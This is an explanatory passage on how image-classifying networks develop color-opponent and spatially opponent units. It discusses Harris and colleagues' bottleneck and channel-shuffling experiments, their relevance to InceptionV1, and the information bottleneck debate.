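Harris and colleagues varied the task and the images more widely, in 2,490 small networks: 300 in each of eight settings and 90 trained on ImageNet. With so many networks, they needed an automatic way to identify color units. They showed each network fully saturated hues, one for each degree of the color wheel, and compared each unit's responses with its response to a black image. A unit is color opponent if at least one hue raises its response above this baseline and at least one lowers it below. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, using gray striped patterns of many orientations,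 widths and positions.

The test would miss some color units in InceptionV1. A unit that applies weights of +1, −0.5 and −0.5 to red, green and blue across its whole window gives 1 for plain red, −1 for plain cyan and 0 for black, so it is color opponent before rectification. An ideal color contrast filter would fail the test because its two halves cancel, giving 0 for every plain hue. A filter whose halves don't quite cancel can pass, however small the remainder, because the test sets no minimum response size.

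Harris and colleagues found far fewer color-opponent units in networks trained to read house numbers than in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10's objects and animals, though spatially opponent units remained common. A house number can be any color, so its hue doesn't help identify the digit. The largest networks still read more than 90% of the digits correctly.

House-number photographs also differ from CIFAR-10 in their colors, so another experiment is a better test. The researchers used CIFAR-10 with its usual labels but randomly exchanged the red, green and blue channels of the images, so a red car could become green or blue. Each image kept its color information, but hues were no longer consistently connected to categories. Without that connection, most of the color-opponent units, which oppose one hue to another, disappeared, while the spatially opponent ones stayed.

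Contrasts between colors survive the shuffling, so a network could still have used them to find borders. But it would have had to learn separate filters for several hues and then combine them, which the networks of Lengyel and colleagues do automatically. The networks trained on shuffled colors apparently learned little of this. They were generally less accurate than networks trained on normal color images, and some were less accurate than those trained on gray images.

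### What a narrow layer does to color

The networks of Harris and colleagues also vary in architecture. Each begins with two convolutional layers that represent the retina. The second has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units, and all the information that later layers receive about the image passes through it. Zero to four more convolutional layers follow, then two layers that produce the classification.

When the second layer was narrow, almost all its units were both color opponent and spatially opponent. When it had only one unit, the share of color-opponent units came close to 100%. Most units in the third layer preferred certain hues but were not opponent, because no hue pushed their response below the baseline. Opponent units became more common again in the fourth layer. When the second layer was wide, this pattern disappeared, and the layers of the deeper networks had similar mixtures of opponent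 and non-opponent units.

Rectification suggests a reason. InceptionV1 often uses two units for opposite signals, since each can report only one direction of a difference. A layer with very few units can't afford such pairs. But a single unit can report both directions if its constant raises the baseline:

$$y=\max(0,\;1+s)$$

For a color signal $s$ between −1 for cyan and +1 for red, the output ranges from 0 to 2, and no value is lost. Black gives 1, red gives more and cyan gives less, so the unit passes the test for opponency. The next layer has more units and can split the signal into separate red and cyan signals. Harris and colleagues similarly suggest that the layer after the narrow one preserves the opponent code for later use.

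The width also affected which hues the units preferred. In narrow layers, most units responded most strongly and most weakly at the extremes of the color channels, often green and magenta. Wide layers in shallow networks also had units that preferred intermediate hues, such as an orange-red. Deeper networks with a narrow layer had the simplest code, in which sensitivity changed almost linearly with hue, and had more units that preferred blue. A shallow network may have to compute specific hues early because it has few later layers, while a deep network can pass on a simple code and compute the details in later layers.

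To find out where the preferred hues come from, the researchers rotated the hues of all training images by 90 degrees. The most common preferences moved to the channel extremes nearest the rotated hues. The preference for orange-red moved the full 90 degrees, to green. The extremes therefore depend on how the image encodes color, while the intermediate hues follow the colors in the photographs.

Harris and colleagues report that networks with random weights never had opponent units, and conclude that training produces them. The test itself could explain part of this result. A random weighted sum of red, green and blue has weights of both signs in three cases out of four, so before rectification it would oppose some hues to others. But if the unit's constant is zero, black gives an output of 0, and after rectification no hue can give less. A second control, which used random weights with the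 same average and spread as those of a trained network, is more convincing. Some units were then opponent, but their number did not depend on the layer as it did after training.

Tests with larger photographs gave weaker results. In networks trained on ImageNet, a narrow layer again had more opponent units, but the effect faded quickly as the layer widened, and the order of the layers appeared only partially in the narrowest networks. These networks classified only 5% to 20% of the images correctly, so they may not have learned enough for a fair comparison. Networks trained on six kinds of scenes classified up to 80% correctly and had many more opponent units, but the order across layers appeared only when the second layer had a single unit.

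InceptionV1 has no layer this narrow. Its first two layers have 64 units each. The narrowest passage in mixed3a and mixed3b that the circuits researchers discuss is the 16 channels in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, and information can bypass it through three other branches. Color information therefore doesn't all have to pass through a few units, which the experiments suggest is one possible reason InceptionV1 separates its color units less strictly by layer than the narrow networks do.

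### Dropping information that the labels don't require

Information theory describes this selection in general terms. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ its label, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the activity of two successive layers, then

$$I(X;T_2)\le I(X;T_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;T_2)\le I(Y;T_1)$$

A layer computes its activity only from the layer before, so it can't recover any information about the image that the earlier layer lost. This limit is called the data processing inequality. A layer can still make the remaining information easier to use, as a black-and-white unit does when it turns several color signals into one.

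A classifier loses no accuracy by discarding information that has no bearing on the label. Suppose an object has one of six equally likely hues, and the label depends only on whether the object is yellow. A layer that identifies the hue carries $\log_2 6=2.58$ bits of information about it, while a unit that only distinguishes yellow from the other hues carries 0.65 bits. Both carry the same 0.65 bits about the label, so the network can discard the other 1.93 bits without causing errors.

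The inequality allows this loss but does not require it. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby went further in 2017, arguing that training has a short phase in which the layers gain information about the label, then a long phase in which they compress the input by discarding detail. They also argued that this compression helps the network with new images. If they are right, training would actively remove hue wherever the labels don't depend on it.

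Andrew Saxe and colleagues raised the main objection in 2018. They found that the compression phase appeared in networks whose units' output levels off at both a minimum and a maximum, but generally not in networks with rectified units, whose output has no upper limit. Some networks also performed well on new data without compressing. InceptionV1 uses rectified units, so there is no reason to assume its training had a compression phase.

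The dispute is harder to settle because color information is difficult to measure. A trained network usually adds no noise, so even a tiny difference in activity preserves information in the strict sense. If a layer multiplies a hue signal by 0.001, the next layer can multiply it by 1,000 and restore it exactly. But researchers who sort the activity into bins 0.01 wide would conclude that most of the hue information had disappeared. The number of bits they find depends on the bin width or the noise they assume.

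Networks that share features across hues discard some hue information. They combine the versions of each feature for different hues, and rotating an image's hues by certain amounts doesn't change the combined result. With sharing in the first two stages, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 70%, so recognizing these categories hardly depends on the lost information. But the networks' design causes this loss, so it isn't evidence that training compresses information on its own.

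The experiment with shuffled channels tests the claim more directly, because training stopped producing most color-opponent units once hue no longer predicted the category. However, the result is only a count of units, and the remaining ones could still carry hue in combination. The color categories in ResNet-18 suggest a partial loss, since the last layer separates hues from different categories more readily than hues from the same category, but the borders are not sharp. In InceptionV1, the line detectors drop hue while other units in the same layer keep it, so the layer can still carry hue even if some of its units don't.

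All of these measurements come from trained networks, but Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim is about the order of events during training. Saxe and colleagues found that networks can compress the irrelevant part of an input while still learning the relevant part, without a separate phase. To see whether this happens with color, researchers could retrain InceptionV1, save its weights at regular intervals and try to recover an object's hue from each layer, adding the same small amount of noise each time. If hue became harder to recover for cars but not for lemons, training would be removing hue information selectively.
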